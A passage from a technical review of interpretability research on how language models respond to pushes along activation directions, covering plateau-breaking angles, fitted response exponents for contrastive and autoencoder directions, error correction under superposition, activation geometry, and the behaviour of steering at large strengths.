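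Lee and Heimersheim also pushed along the dictionary entries themselves, choosing latents that were inactive in the text. Every kind of latent had more effect than isotropic directions. How the latents compared with mixtures depended on the autoencoder. Latents from sparser autoencoders, which use fewer latents per token, had more effect, and latents from end-to-end autoencoders had no more effect than those from ordinary ones. Lee and Heimersheim note that latents from sparser autoencoders may simply be better aligned with the directions in which activations vary most, which would explain the sparsity result. They averaged the KL divergence over all tokens, which hides the length of individual plateaus, and the individual curves they looked at were less clear-cut.

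### Contrastive directions

None of these comparisons included a direction that researchers had good independent reason to regard as a feature. Later preliminary experiments on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B therefore used contrastive directions from English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell, and male to female, each derived from thirty matched prompts per class. The experimenters rotated the activations of ten held-out prompts from one class toward the other class, at layer 2 in Gemma and Llama and layer 7 in Qwen. For comparison, they rotated the same activations toward differences between random web texts and toward autoencoder latents.

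The second-to-last layer responded to the contrastive directions at much smaller angles than to the random directions. The autoencoder latents behaved much like the random directions, whether the experimenters chose the latents most active on the prompt, those most active on the opposite class, or random ones. The ordering was the same when they added vectors instead of rotating, measured KL divergence or cosine distance, or pushed at layer 8 of Gemma.

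A milder form of the earlier flaw may have affected this comparison. The English-to-Mandarin direction is the Mandarin mean minus the English mean, so pushing an English activation along it removes what English activations share as well as adding what Mandarin activations share. The random directions have no such link to the prompt. Starting from texts unrelated to the concept avoids the problem, at least for concepts such as gender.

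In 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared contrastive directions for wealth and gender with random directions in Gemma-2-9B, starting from ordinary web text. The median response to the contrastive directions was still larger. At every angle, they had the larger effect for at least 63% of the 30 starting texts. The difference is therefore reliable on average, but for some texts a random direction has as much effect or more. The random directions were isotropic, which is the weaker baseline.

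### Comparing a direction with mixtures

High sensitivity to a direction is weak evidence on its own that the direction is a feature, because a model can also be sensitive to a direction if activations vary a lot along it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore tested whether a model responds more to a candidate direction than to blends of it with another candidate.

They turned two directions into unit vectors d₁ and d₂, perpendicular to each other and to the activation a. A mixture is

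d(φ) = cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂

where φ = 0° gives the first direction, 90° the second and 45° an even blend. For each φ they measured the plateau-breaking angle θ(φ).

Their model of the response R to a perturbation v is

R(v) = F(Σ wᵢ |fᵢ·v|^p)

where each fᵢ is a feature direction, wᵢ ≥ 0 is the model's sensitivity to it, and F is an increasing function. The exponent p determines how the effects of several components combine. A rotation by θ toward d(φ) moves the activation by

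v = sin θ · ‖a‖ · d(φ) − (1 − cos θ) · a

The second term is perpendicular to d₁ and d₂, so it drops out. If d₁ and d₂ are the only features that matter for v, the argument of F becomes

(sin θ · ‖a‖)^p · [w₁ (cos φ)^p + w₂ (sin φ)^p]

The plateau breaks when this reaches some fixed level ξ. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the angles at which the pure directions break it. Setting φ to 0° and 90° gives w₁‖a‖^p = ξ/(sin θ₁)^p and w₂‖a‖^p = ξ/(sin θ₂)^p. Substituting these and dividing by ξ leaves

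(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)^p + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)^p = 1

This is the equation of a superellipse, |x|^p + |y|^p = 1, which is a circle at p = 2 and bulges outward toward a square as p grows. The sensitivities, the activation's length and the function F have all cancelled. The flat start of KL divergence therefore can't raise p above 2 by itself, since squaring a readout changes F but not the order in which directions reach a matching threshold.

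If both pure directions break the plateau at the same angle θ₁, an even mixture breaks it when

sin θ / sin θ₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

The ratio is 1 at p = 2 and 1.05 at p = 2.3, and it approaches 1.41 as p grows. If θ₁ = 20°, the even mixture would break the plateau at 21° for p = 2.3 and at about 29° in the limit of large p.

### Why p = 2 cannot favour every feature

At p = 2 the sum is a quadratic form:

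Σ wᵢ (fᵢ·v)² = vᵀAv, with A = Σ wᵢ fᵢfᵢᵀ

A is a symmetric matrix with one row per residual stream dimension, so it has at most that many nonzero eigenvalues. Under superposition there are more features than dimensions, and A cannot make all of them stand out. For example, if three equally weighted features lie 60° apart in a plane, the sum of the squared projections is 1.5 for every unit vector in the plane, so the response is the same along the three features as along any other direction in the plane.

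Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim add that the problem remains even without superposition. Suppose two perpendicular features have sensitivities 4 and 1. An even mixture of them then has a sensitivity of 2.5, higher than the weaker feature's. If the sensitivities are equal, the response is the same in every direction.

An exponent above 2 removes this limit but doesn't guarantee that features stand out. In the example of three features in a plane, p = 3 gives a sum of 1.25 along each feature and 1.30 halfway between two neighbours. The sum is larger along the features only when p is above 4. Large models are a less extreme case because their features are nearly perpendicular.

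### The measured exponents

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted p for six kinds of direction in Gemma-2-9B. They built 33 contrastive directions: 14 for concepts such as tense, honesty and refusal, 10 for natural languages and 9 for programming languages. Of the 528 pairs, they kept the 318 with a cosine similarity below 0.1, because making strongly overlapping directions perpendicular changes what they represent. The autoencoder directions were the 33 most active latents in a dictionary of about 16,000. The MELBO directions were unit vectors optimised to move a later layer's activations as far as possible, with no concept specified.

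They also tested three controls: isotropic random directions, the principal components of the activations (the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most), and averages of 30 differences between randomly paired texts. The last is the strictest control because it is built like a contrastive direction, except that the pairs share no concept.

| Kind of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p | Extra push for an even mixture, at the mean p |
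|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| Autoencoder latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Differences of random texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

The last column follows from the formula for even mixtures. The effect is small, and the main evidence for it is that it appears consistently in the candidate features and is close to zero in all the controls. The evidence is good for contrastive directions and weaker for MELBO, whose interval almost reaches 2 and overlaps the strictest control's interval.

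Contrastive directions also gave exponents above 2 in the five other models in which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim had found plateaus. The mean exponent for these directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 in every variation of model, layer, readout, threshold and text that they tried. When they gradually turned the directions from 40 contrastive pairs toward random ones, the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0, so the exponent depends on how closely a direction aligns with the contrastive one.

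A quadratic response can also produce an exponent other than 2 for a single pair. Suppose d₁ and d₂ move the late-layer activations equally far, and the two movements have a cosine similarity of −0.11. They partly cancel, so an even mixture needs about 6% more push for the same effect, as it would at p = 2.4. A positive similarity would give an exponent below 2. Averaging over hundreds of pairs should remove most of this effect, unless the candidate features tend to oppose each other downstream. The mixing angle φ runs from 0° to 90°, so each pair is tested with only one combination of signs. Repeating the fits with one direction reversed would be a simple check for this effect, because cancellation would become reinforcement, while the response model predicts the same exponent.

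### What a true feature might look like

The fitted exponents may understate how strongly the model favours its own features, because contrastive directions only approximate them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this in a two-layer network with 1,024 neurons and known features. The network's task is to remove noise from inputs in which two of 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features are on. Pairs of true feature directions gave exponents between 3 and 3.4, and the exponent was highest with the most features. When the test directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true ones, the exponent dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6.

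The exponent of about 2.3 in language models is therefore compatible with a much higher exponent for the true features. The toy network can't show that the true features have a higher one, because its designers built in the suppression of small inputs by applying tanh³, which is almost flat around zero, to its hidden values. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use the network to check their method and put little weight on its exact exponents.

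Overlap with other features could also lower the fitted exponent. The derivation counts only the contributions of d₁ and d₂, but the push also overlaps slightly with each of the other features, and there may be a great many of them. Suppose the true exponent is 3 and Gemma-2-9B's 3,584-dimensional stream holds 134,000 equally sensitive features in random directions. Their overlaps with the push would then add up to about as much as d₁ contributes when the push is purely along d₁. An even mixture of d₁ and d₂ would need 5.4% more push than a pure direction, instead of 12%, and the fit would give p ≈ 2.36. The boundary would still match a superellipse to within a fraction of a percent, so the good fits that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report don't show that the other features are negligible.

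Their warning about using the exponent to search for features matters more in practice. In preliminary experiments, they looked for directions that maximise p and found some with high exponents that didn't otherwise behave like features. They conclude that p > 2 is probably necessary for a direction to be a feature, but not sufficient.

### Two results for autoencoder latents

In the experiments on three models, autoencoder latents broke the plateau no sooner than random directions, yet they have an exponent of 2.28 in Gemma-2-9B. Both results can be true because they come from different comparisons. The first compares the angle at which a latent breaks the plateau with the angle for a random direction. The second divides out each latent's own angle and measures whether blends of two latents need a larger push than the latents themselves. Two latents that each break the plateau at 50° could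 therefore have an exponent of 2.28 even if random directions also break it at 50°. Conversely, a principal component can be very sensitive and still have an exponent of 2.

Under the response model, though, the two results are not fully independent. For an even mixture of k equally sensitive perpendicular features, the required push is k^(1/2 − 1/p) times the push needed for one feature. At p = 2.28, the increase is 4% for two features but 53% for a thousand. If random directions were mixtures of a thousand such latents, latents should break the plateau clearly sooner than random directions, but they did not in the three-model experiments.

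A likely reason is that the model is more sensitive to some directions than others. Differences between random texts lean toward the directions in which activations vary most, and they may contain components to which the model is more sensitive than to the average latent. The latents were also selected differently, because the exponents come from those most active across a large sample of web text. Measuring the plateau-breaking angles of those same latents against mixtures of many latents would show whether the model of the response holds beyond pairs of latents.

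### Very small pushes and the role of context

For very small pushes, p is close to 2 in any smooth network, because a small push v changes the output by approximately Jv, and the squared length of Jv is a quadratic form in v. An exponent above 2 is therefore a property of the boundary, where the push is large, and not of sensitivity near the starting point.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured this local sensitivity in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. For a small push αv, the KL divergence is about half the variance of the logit shift, which they write as

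½α² vᵀGv, with G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

where J is the Jacobian from the activation to the logits and p is here the vector of next-token probabilities. To count the directions that carry most of the sensitivity, they used the eigenvalues λ of G:

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

This measure equals k if k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Its median was 24.8 for Gemma, 23.3 for Qwen, 30.1 for Mistral and 47.2 for Llama, about 1% of the stream's dimensions. It was between 8 and 13 in early layers and between 37 and 97 in late ones.

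Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) used a matrix of the same kind in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* to separate sensitive directions from insensitive ones, then pushed equally far in each group. The KL divergences differed between the two groups by orders of magnitude at almost every layer, and the gap usually widened toward the end of the network.

These results help explain why isotropic directions make a weak baseline. A random unit vector in 3,584 dimensions has only about 8% of its length in any given 25-dimensional subspace. If 25 directions shared all the sensitivity equally, a push within them would have about 12 times the effect of a random push of the same length. Shafran and Geva found that contrastive directions were 90% more sensitive than random ones, a clear advantage, though they were still far from the most sensitive directions.

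The most sensitive directions also change with the text. For each of 50 concepts, Shafran and Geva computed the direction that most increases the probability of words linked to the concept, and they did this separately in eight neutral texts. In early layers, the directions for the same concept were nearly perpendicular across texts. In later layers, their cosine similarity was still below 0.2 in most models. When used in another text, a direction kept less than a tenth of its alignment with the concept's words at an early layer, and at most 40% at later layers.

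Each concept could still have a shared feature direction. The best local direction uses every available way of raising those words' probabilities, including ones that work only in that text, and the shared direction could be a small part of it. But a part that small wouldn't make a fixed direction highly effective in every text.

A larger change in the output also doesn't always mean a larger increase in the probability of a particular answer. Shafran and Geva gave a model the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and considered a push along a contrastive direction for green. The model was more than three times as sensitive to the push at the last token as at earlier ones. But a small push at the word "green" raised the probability of answering "green" 3.2 times as much as one at the last token, because it moved the output mostly toward that answer.

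Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use the same feature directions and sensitivities for every text in their response model, and they fit its exponents to median responses over 30 texts. Fitting each text separately would show whether the model favours the candidate directions in individual texts or only on average.

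## Why would training produce flat regions?

Randomly initialised models respond almost linearly to changes in the residual stream, and flat regions appear as the models learn, so training must either favour these regions or produce them as a side effect. The most detailed explanation is error correction, in which later layers suppress small unwanted components of an activation. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed how a network could use error correction to compute with more features than it has dimensions. Heimersheim and Mendel designed their GPT-2 experiment to look for signs of error correction.

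### The argument for error correction

Suppose a layer represents m features as unit vectors φ₁ to φ_m in d dimensions. Each feature is either on or off, and the activation a is the sum of the vectors of the features that are on. If m is greater than d, the vectors can't all be at right angles to each other, so some of them overlap.

Overlap creates interference. A later layer can check whether feature k is on by taking the dot product of φ_k with the activation:

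φ_k · a = b_k + Σ b_j (φ_k · φ_j)

Here b is 1 for a feature that is on and 0 for one that is off, and the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is the interference, an error that depends on which other features are on. Weights can interfere in a similar way. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives an example from a trained model predicting "E" after "IN" in a capitalised paper title. The strongest direct connection from "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. This connection can only make predictions worse, so we would not expect the model to learn it unless it shared weights with something useful.

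Computing on features can amplify the interference. Hänni and colleagues study a layer that determines, for every pair of features, whether both are on. One neuron per pair would take 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features, so their design shares neurons among pairs. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it fires only if at least two features in its subset are on. Averaging the neurons connected to both features of a pair gives the answer for that pair, plus small errors from other features in the same subsets. They also prove that a layer with random weights can compute these answers, with an output error at most about √s times the input error, ignoring logarithmic factors, where s is the number of features that are on. With s = 50, that is at most a factor of about 7 per layer. Hänni and colleagues say only that errors "potentially" grow exponentially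 with depth.

To stop this growth, they insert a correction layer after each computing layer. It relies on a function made of two ReLUs:

round(x) = 3 · [max(0, x − 1/3) − max(0, x − 2/3)]

Two ReLUs can make a step that is 0 below 1/3 and 1 above 2/3, and eight can make a staircase from −2 to 2 that is flat within 1/3 of every integer. The correction layer reads each feature, adds its value with a random sign to a random set of about √(d/s) neurons, and uses the staircase to round every neuron's total to the nearest integer. If the interference at each neuron is below 1/3, rounding removes all of it, and the only interference left in the output comes from the output's own feature vectors. Rounding also removes the effect of an added vector that changes each neuron's total by too little to cross a step, which would make the response flat.

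This shows that error correction is sufficient for deep computation in superposition, but not that it is necessary. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, point out that Hänni and colleagues prove no lower bounds, meaning limits that apply to every possible network. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim write that a network computing in superposition must correct errors, which is a stronger claim than the theorems prove. A network could instead keep its computations shallow, so that errors have few layers to grow in.

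The theory also assumes that features are binary and that few are on at once. Rounding would destroy information if a feature's strength mattered. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of features in real networks are sparse.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has 10,000 features, represented by unit vectors in random directions, and 50 of them are on. Suppose also that the next layer treats a feature as on if its reading exceeds 0.5. The overlap between two random unit vectors in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d. The interference on any inactive feature is the sum of 50 such overlaps, so its standard deviation is √(50/d), where d is 768 for GPT-2 small and 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B.

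| | d = 768 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the interference | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Distance from 0 to the threshold, in standard deviations | 1.96 | 4.5 |
| Inactive features that cross the threshold | about 250 | 0.03 on average |
| Active features that fall below it | about 1 | almost none |

In 4,096 dimensions, the threshold recovers the original 50 features, so the next layer starts without errors. In 768 dimensions, the layer passes on about 300 features, most of them false. Their interference has a standard deviation of 0.62, so about 2,100 inactive features cross the threshold in the next layer.

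Without a threshold, errors grow even in 4,096 dimensions. If each layer passes on every reading, including the small wrong ones, and writes it along a new random direction, the standard deviation of the interference rises from 0.11 to 0.21, 0.34 and 0.54 over the next three layers. It rises because 10,000 small errors together outweigh 50 real features. Once the errors dominate, the interference grows by a factor of about √(m/d) = 1.6 per layer. With fewer features than dimensions, the interference would level off, so this argument for error correction depends on superposition.

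It is unclear how many features are active at once in real models. Giglemiani and colleagues found about 21 active latents per activation in GPT-2 small. With 21 active features of equal strength, the example would give about 12 false activations in 768 dimensions. Heimersheim and Mendel assumed around 100 active features out of 20,000, which would give about 1,650. If their assumption is closer to the truth, a simple threshold can't be enough unless the features overlap much less than random directions do.

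The example also shows that the theorems, which describe very large networks, don't directly cover models of today's size. At d = 4,096, each neuron in the correction layer of Hänni and colleagues would collect interference from about 22 features, with a standard deviation of 0.52, which is too much for a margin of 1/3. The simple threshold avoids the problem by giving every feature its own neurons, but a layer has enough neurons to do this for only a limited number of features.

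### Why a feature direction would break the plateau sooner

A threshold also produces a flat response followed by a jump. In the example, the activation has a length of about √50 = 7.1. Rotating it by θ toward a random direction, at fixed length, lowers the average reading of the active features to cos θ. The interference keeps the same standard deviation, because that depends only on the length. These are the results for d = 4,096:

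| Rotation toward a random direction | Average reading of an active feature | Active features lost, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.94 | 0 |
| 40° | 0.77 | 0.4 |
| 50° | 0.64 | 5 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 25 |
| 70° | 0.34 | 46 |

Almost nothing changes up to 40°, and then most of the features disappear over the next 20°. Rotating by θ toward an inactive feature instead raises that feature's reading to 7.1 · sin θ, which reaches 0.5 at about 4°. A 4° rotation toward a random direction typically changes the same reading by only 0.008, because the movement is spread over 4,096 dimensions.

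One additional feature among 51 may not change the output much, so a measured plateau can extend well past 4°. The exponents for candidate feature directions are also only slightly above 2, a far smaller advantage than a sharp threshold would produce. Thresholds in real models may be softer, and the candidate directions may only partly match the true features.

### Do trained networks correct errors?

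Hänni and colleagues chose the weights of their correction layer by hand, which leaves open whether training finds something similar. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output max(0, x) for each of 100 inputs, of which about two were nonzero at a time. With the usual squared error, the network computed half of the outputs perfectly and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more, it learned all 100 about equally well. It used 5 to 7 neurons for each input and each neuron for 10 to 12 inputs.

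This network computes in superposition but has almost no flat region. Its neurons have no bias, so doubling the whole input doubles the output. Suppose one input is at 1 and a second rises from 0. The second input's neurons start at about −0.02 and gain about 0.34 per unit of that input, so they begin to fire when it reaches about 0.06. The network limits interference mainly by making its outputs slightly too small, which reduces the leak from active inputs into the outputs of inactive ones. But errors have little chance to accumulate in one layer, and we don't know whether deeper networks would develop correction layers.

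In *A tale of three theories*, Vaintrob (2026) trained the kind of noise-removing network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later used to check their fitted exponents. Even with about three times as many inputs as hidden neurons, training produced an orderly solution, in which most input weights were close to 0 and the others clustered around a common size. But the network's tanh³ function makes noise easy to suppress. Vaintrob also had to rebalance the loss, because when most of the correct entries are 0, a network can get a low plain squared error by returning zero everywhere.

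So in both experiments, the solution in superposition depended on replacing the plain squared error. Language models train on cross-entropy, which neither experiment used.

### Explanations that don't need superposition

Lawrence Chan, a co-author of the paper by Hänni and colleagues, was the commenter who doubted that the GPT-2 results were evidence about superposition. Chan's example is a multiple-choice question that follows five worked examples. Changing the worked examples changes the activations slightly but not the correct answer, so the logits of a model that answers correctly can't vary much. Training doesn't force the model to be consistent around activations that no text produces. Pushes in random directions also have little effect in any model that reads information along particular directions, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to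 all of them.

Heimersheim replied that correct behaviour explains why a model would be insensitive, but not what mechanism makes it so. Heimersheim still thought error correction was necessary, though it could be as simple as ReLU neurons that fire only when their input is large enough.

Chan's account gives a good reason for training to favour flat regions, but it doesn't predict the shape of the response curves. If later layers only read fixed directions linearly, a random push would have a small effect proportional to its size, with no jump. The exponent would also be exactly 2, whereas contrastive directions have exponents slightly above 2. Neither the jumps nor the higher exponents require superposition, since thresholds could exist in a network with few features.

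Training may also make networks robust for reasons unrelated to interference. *Simple versus Short* describes one such reason in Bayesian learning, which gives more weight to solutions whose fit worsens slowly as their parameters change. For example, a machine might read a program symbol by symbol, with a small probability q of misreading a symbol each time it reads one. If one misreading ruins the result, the chance of an error grows in proportion to q. If the program survives any single misreading, the chance grows only in proportion to q². Bayesian learning therefore gives more weight to the robust program than to a fragile one of equal length.

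The misreadings in this argument affect the program's code, which corresponds to a network's weights and not its activations. It is also unknown whether neural network training shares this preference. *Simple versus Short* suggests that self-repair by backup attention heads might be a sign that it does. Shinkle and Heimersheim mention more direct evidence from Novak and colleagues (2018), who found that neural networks are less sensitive to input changes near the training data.

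Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim discuss a third explanation, in which natural activations lie on a manifold, a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. Later layers might move activations that are slightly off this surface back onto it. Such a model would correct errors without fixed feature directions, because the directions to suppress would depend on the position on the surface. They consider this explanation broadly consistent with their results.

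### The geometry around natural activations

Finlayson and colleagues looked for correction by comparing natural activations with three kinds of artificial ones. Norm-matched activations have random directions and realistic lengths. For shuffled activations, they permuted each coordinate separately among the natural activations, which preserves its mean and variance. Gaussian activations have the same mean and covariance as natural ones.

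Along the circular paths on which they measured speed, they also measured norm growth, the factor by which one or more layers f change the activation's length:

growth(θ) = ‖f(a(θ))‖ / ‖a(θ)‖

Some experiments removed all context except the beginning-of-text token, so attention had little information to bring in and the results mostly reflect the MLPs.

In most layers, natural activations were in a region where the norm grew modestly, and growth was much higher further around the circle. Norm-matched activations were usually outside such regions. Shuffled and Gaussian activations were inside them, but many layers shortened these activations, whereas natural activations generally get longer. A layer can shorten an activation only by adding a vector that points partly against it, which is unlikely by chance in thousands of dimensions.

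Norm growth separated natural from artificial activations well in some layers and hardly at all in others. The speed barrier, the peak in speed between two activations, also separated them well. The table gives the AUROC for each measure.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm growth, natural vs Gaussian, best layer | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.965 |
| Norm growth, natural vs Gaussian, worst layer | 0.555 | 0.618 | 0.478 |
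| Speed barrier, natural vs Gaussian pairs | 0.963 | 0.984 | 0.938 |
| Speed barrier, natural vs shuffled pairs | 0.980 | 0.996 | 0.986 |

A single layer produced no significant difference in speed between natural and artificial activations. The barriers appeared only over several layers, which is consistent with the gradual sharpening in GPT-2 Large. Finlayson and colleagues also drew spheres through three natural activations at a time in OLMo. The three low-speed basins lay close together in one hemisphere, with barriers between them. On spheres along language directions in Llama, English, Chinese and Greek activations each had their own basin, and the English one was the largest.

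Artificial activations also became more like natural ones as they moved through the model. Finlayson and colleagues inserted 128 activations of each kind at different layers of Llama and tracked how fast their norms grew. The norms of norm-matched activations grew very fast at first, then slowly, and then approached the natural growth rate. Shuffled and Gaussian activations also approached that rate. They see this as evidence of error correction spread over many layers. But norm growth is a single number per layer, and an activation could match it while pointing in a direction that no text produces. Measuring the distance to the nearest natural activations at each layer would be a stronger test.

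The threshold explanation fits some of this geometry. In the worked example with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector as long as a real activation gives readings with a standard deviation of 0.11, so almost no feature reaches the threshold of 0.5. Two such vectors would both leave the next layer's features off, so there would be no barrier between them. In 768 dimensions, a random vector would switch on about 250 features by chance, most of them barely above the threshold, and a small rotation would swap many of them for others. This might explain why Heimersheim and Mendel found no plateaus around random activations in GPT-2 small, while artificial activations in the three larger models, all with 4,096 dimensions, sit in regions of low speed. But the example predicts nothing about norm growth, because its features have no connection to the activation's length.

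The other explanations fit the geometry as well. A return to the manifold would directly explain the drift toward natural behaviour. Chan's argument implies low sensitivity around natural activations, but doesn't explain why artificial ones would be in low-speed regions too. Finlayson and colleagues' experiments therefore support some form of correction, but are weak evidence that superposition causes it.

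### Tests that could separate the explanations

Giglemiani and colleagues found that artificial activations made by combining plausible latents had weaker plateaus than real activations. This is a problem for the simplest version of the threshold theory, in which every feature has its own independent threshold, because any sparse combination of features at normal strengths should then have a plateau. The result favours explanations in which the combination of features matters, such as the manifold explanation, unless the latents differ too much from the model's true features.

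The explanations make different predictions for at least three experiments:

| Experiment | Correction of interference | Robustness without superposition | Return to a manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train networks on the same task with ever more dimensions, until there are more dimensions than features | Plateaus shrink or disappear | Plateaus remain | Plateaus remain |
| Combine true features that never occur together in the data | Plateau, if few features are on | No clear prediction | Weak plateau or none |
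| Push an activation toward that of the same token in a slightly different context | Flat until a feature crosses its threshold | Flat if the correct prediction is the same | Output changes steadily, because the push stays on the surface |

Finlayson and colleagues expect activations of the same token in similar contexts to lie on a low-dimensional manifold, but they haven't tested this. Janiak and colleagues found nearly straight curves between similar prompts, which fits the manifold explanation, but such short paths are a weak test of it.

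Changing the number of dimensions is the most direct test of superposition. The results would be difficult to interpret in a language model, because nobody knows how many features the model has, and a wider model may learn more of them. Small networks trained on artificial tasks avoid this problem because the experimenter sets the number of features, but they would need several layers, a standard activation function and a cross-entropy loss to resemble language models in the respects that matter here.

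## What happens when the push becomes very large?

Error correction and its rivals try to explain the flat start of the response curve. The curve also levels off at the other end, and this saturation has a simpler explanation. Because of normalisation, every block responds only to the direction of h + αv. If v is perpendicular to h, the push turns the stream by

θ = arctan(α‖v‖ / ‖h‖)

A push perpendicular to the activation rotates it by 45° if the push is as long as the activation, 72° if it is three times as long, and 84° if it is ten times as long. The angle always stays below 90°. Because layer normalization rescales the result to a standard length, the next block receives almost the same input from a push ten times the activation's length as from one a hundred times its length.

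### The limit of a strong push

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved where the logits end up. In their formula for the steered logits, W · LN(h + αv + R(α)), the later blocks' contribution R(α) stays below a fixed size however large α becomes, because each block normalises its input. Eventually αv outgrows everything else in the stream, and the logits approach

W · LN(v) for large positive α, and W · LN(−v) for large negative α

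Neither expression contains h, so the logits no longer depend on the prompt.

The proof assumes that the model normalises the input to every attention and MLP sublayer, and the residual stream before the unembedding. The steering vector v must be nonzero at every token. If the model uses LayerNorm, the entries of v must also not all be equal, because LayerNorm subtracts their mean. The limit is the same function of v regardless of which layer v is added to.

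The theorem doesn't specify how large α has to be. Suppose the push is ten times as long as the activation, and the later blocks together add a vector twenty times as long as the activation. The final stream is then still far from the direction of v. But the original activation was only a small part of each later block's input, so what those blocks added probably depended little on the prompt. The output can therefore become nearly independent of the prompt well before it matches W · LN(v).

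In a 2023 online discussion of GPT-2 XL, researchers used normalisation to explain why very large steering coefficients sometimes left the text readable. The steering vector at one token is then much larger than anything later blocks add there, so the prediction at that token hardly changes after the steered layer. But attention reads the normalised stream, so other tokens receive the vector's direction at an ordinary size. The model can still continue sensibly if the rest of the text doesn't depend on the information at the overwritten token, though steering every token removes this protection.

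### Why most tokens rise and then fall

Taimeskhanov and colleagues use their simplified model to study what happens before the limit. Each context has its own vector h, which training can set freely, and the logits are W · h. Concepts are separate groups of tokens. Every context contains tokens from only one concept, and a token is more likely to follow a context from its own concept than a context from another. The model reproduces the probabilities in its training data exactly.

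The steering vector is the contrastive direction between contexts that show the target concept (the positive set) and contexts that don't (the negative set). Because the logits are linear in h, adding αv raises the logit of each token z by αM(z), apart from a constant that is the same for all tokens. M(z) is the token's log-odds between the two sets:

M(z) = average of ln p(z) over the positive contexts − average of ln p(z) over the negative contexts

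Steering therefore tilts the original probabilities:

p_α(z) = p(z) · e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · e^(αM(z′))

Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

d/dα ln p_α(z) = M(z) − M̄(α), with M̄(α) = Σ p_α(z′) · M(z′)

M̄(α) is the average of M under the steered probabilities. As α grows, a token's probability rises while its M is above this average and falls once its M is below it.

The average M̄ rises with α because its derivative is the variance of M under the steered probabilities, which is positive unless all tokens have the same M. As α goes from −∞ to +∞, M̄ rises from the lowest M to the highest and passes every value in between exactly once. The probability of each token with an M in between therefore has a single peak, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues call a bump. The token with the highest M gains probability at every α, and the token with the lowest M loses probability at every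 α.

For example, take three tokens with M = 2, 1 and −1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90:

| α | Token with M = 2 | Token with M = 1 | Token with M = −1 | Average M̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | −0.79 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 1.67 |

The middle token gains probability at first because it fits the concept better than the token that dominates at the start. Its probability peaks at α = 1.73, where M̄ reaches 1, and then falls as the token with M = 2 gains.

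Suppose the first two tokens make up the target concept. Their combined probability F is 0.10, 0.49, 0.91 and 0.99 at the four strengths, which is an S-shaped curve. The general reason is that

d/dα ln(F / (1 − F)) = average M inside the concept − average M outside it

with both averages weighted by the steered probabilities. If this gap were constant, F would follow an exact logistic curve. In the example it grows only from 2.1 toward 3, so the curve is close to logistic. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that M is positive for every token in the target concept and zero or negative for all others. The gap is therefore always positive and the concept's probability always rises. It also follows that tokens outside the concept peak at smaller strengths than tokens inside it.

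A concept's total probability can keep rising while the probabilities of most of its tokens fall. At α = 3, the example model picks a concept token 99% of the time, but about 70% of those picks are the same token. This may be one reason strongly steered models repeat themselves.

For concepts that contain neither the highest nor the lowest M, Taimeskhanov and colleagues write that the probability returns to its unsteered value at large strengths, but according to their theorem it goes to zero.

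### What the simplified model gets right and wrong

The theory also predicts how steering affects cross-entropy. For small α, the increase is

½α² × the variance of M, averaged over contexts

There is no term proportional to α because the unsteered model is assumed to fit its data perfectly, so any push makes it worse. Real models don't fit perfectly, and a small push in some directions could in principle improve the fit. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text and found that it was U-shaped around α = 0 in all the models they tested.

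The simplified model is wrong about large strengths because it has no normalisation. Its logits grow without limit, all the probability ends up on the tokens with the highest M, and the cross-entropy keeps increasing, eventually by about 2.8 per unit of α in the three-token example. In the real models the cross-entropy levelled off, as expected, because a transformer's output probabilities approach fixed values, which can be spread over several tokens.

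The tests covered eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, and twelve concepts such as joy, evil and medicine. The plots show the eight tokens that were most probable at α = 200. Most of their curves have a bump, and a few rise throughout. This selection leaves out any token that peaked early and then disappeared, so the plots test the bump better than they test the order in which tokens peak.

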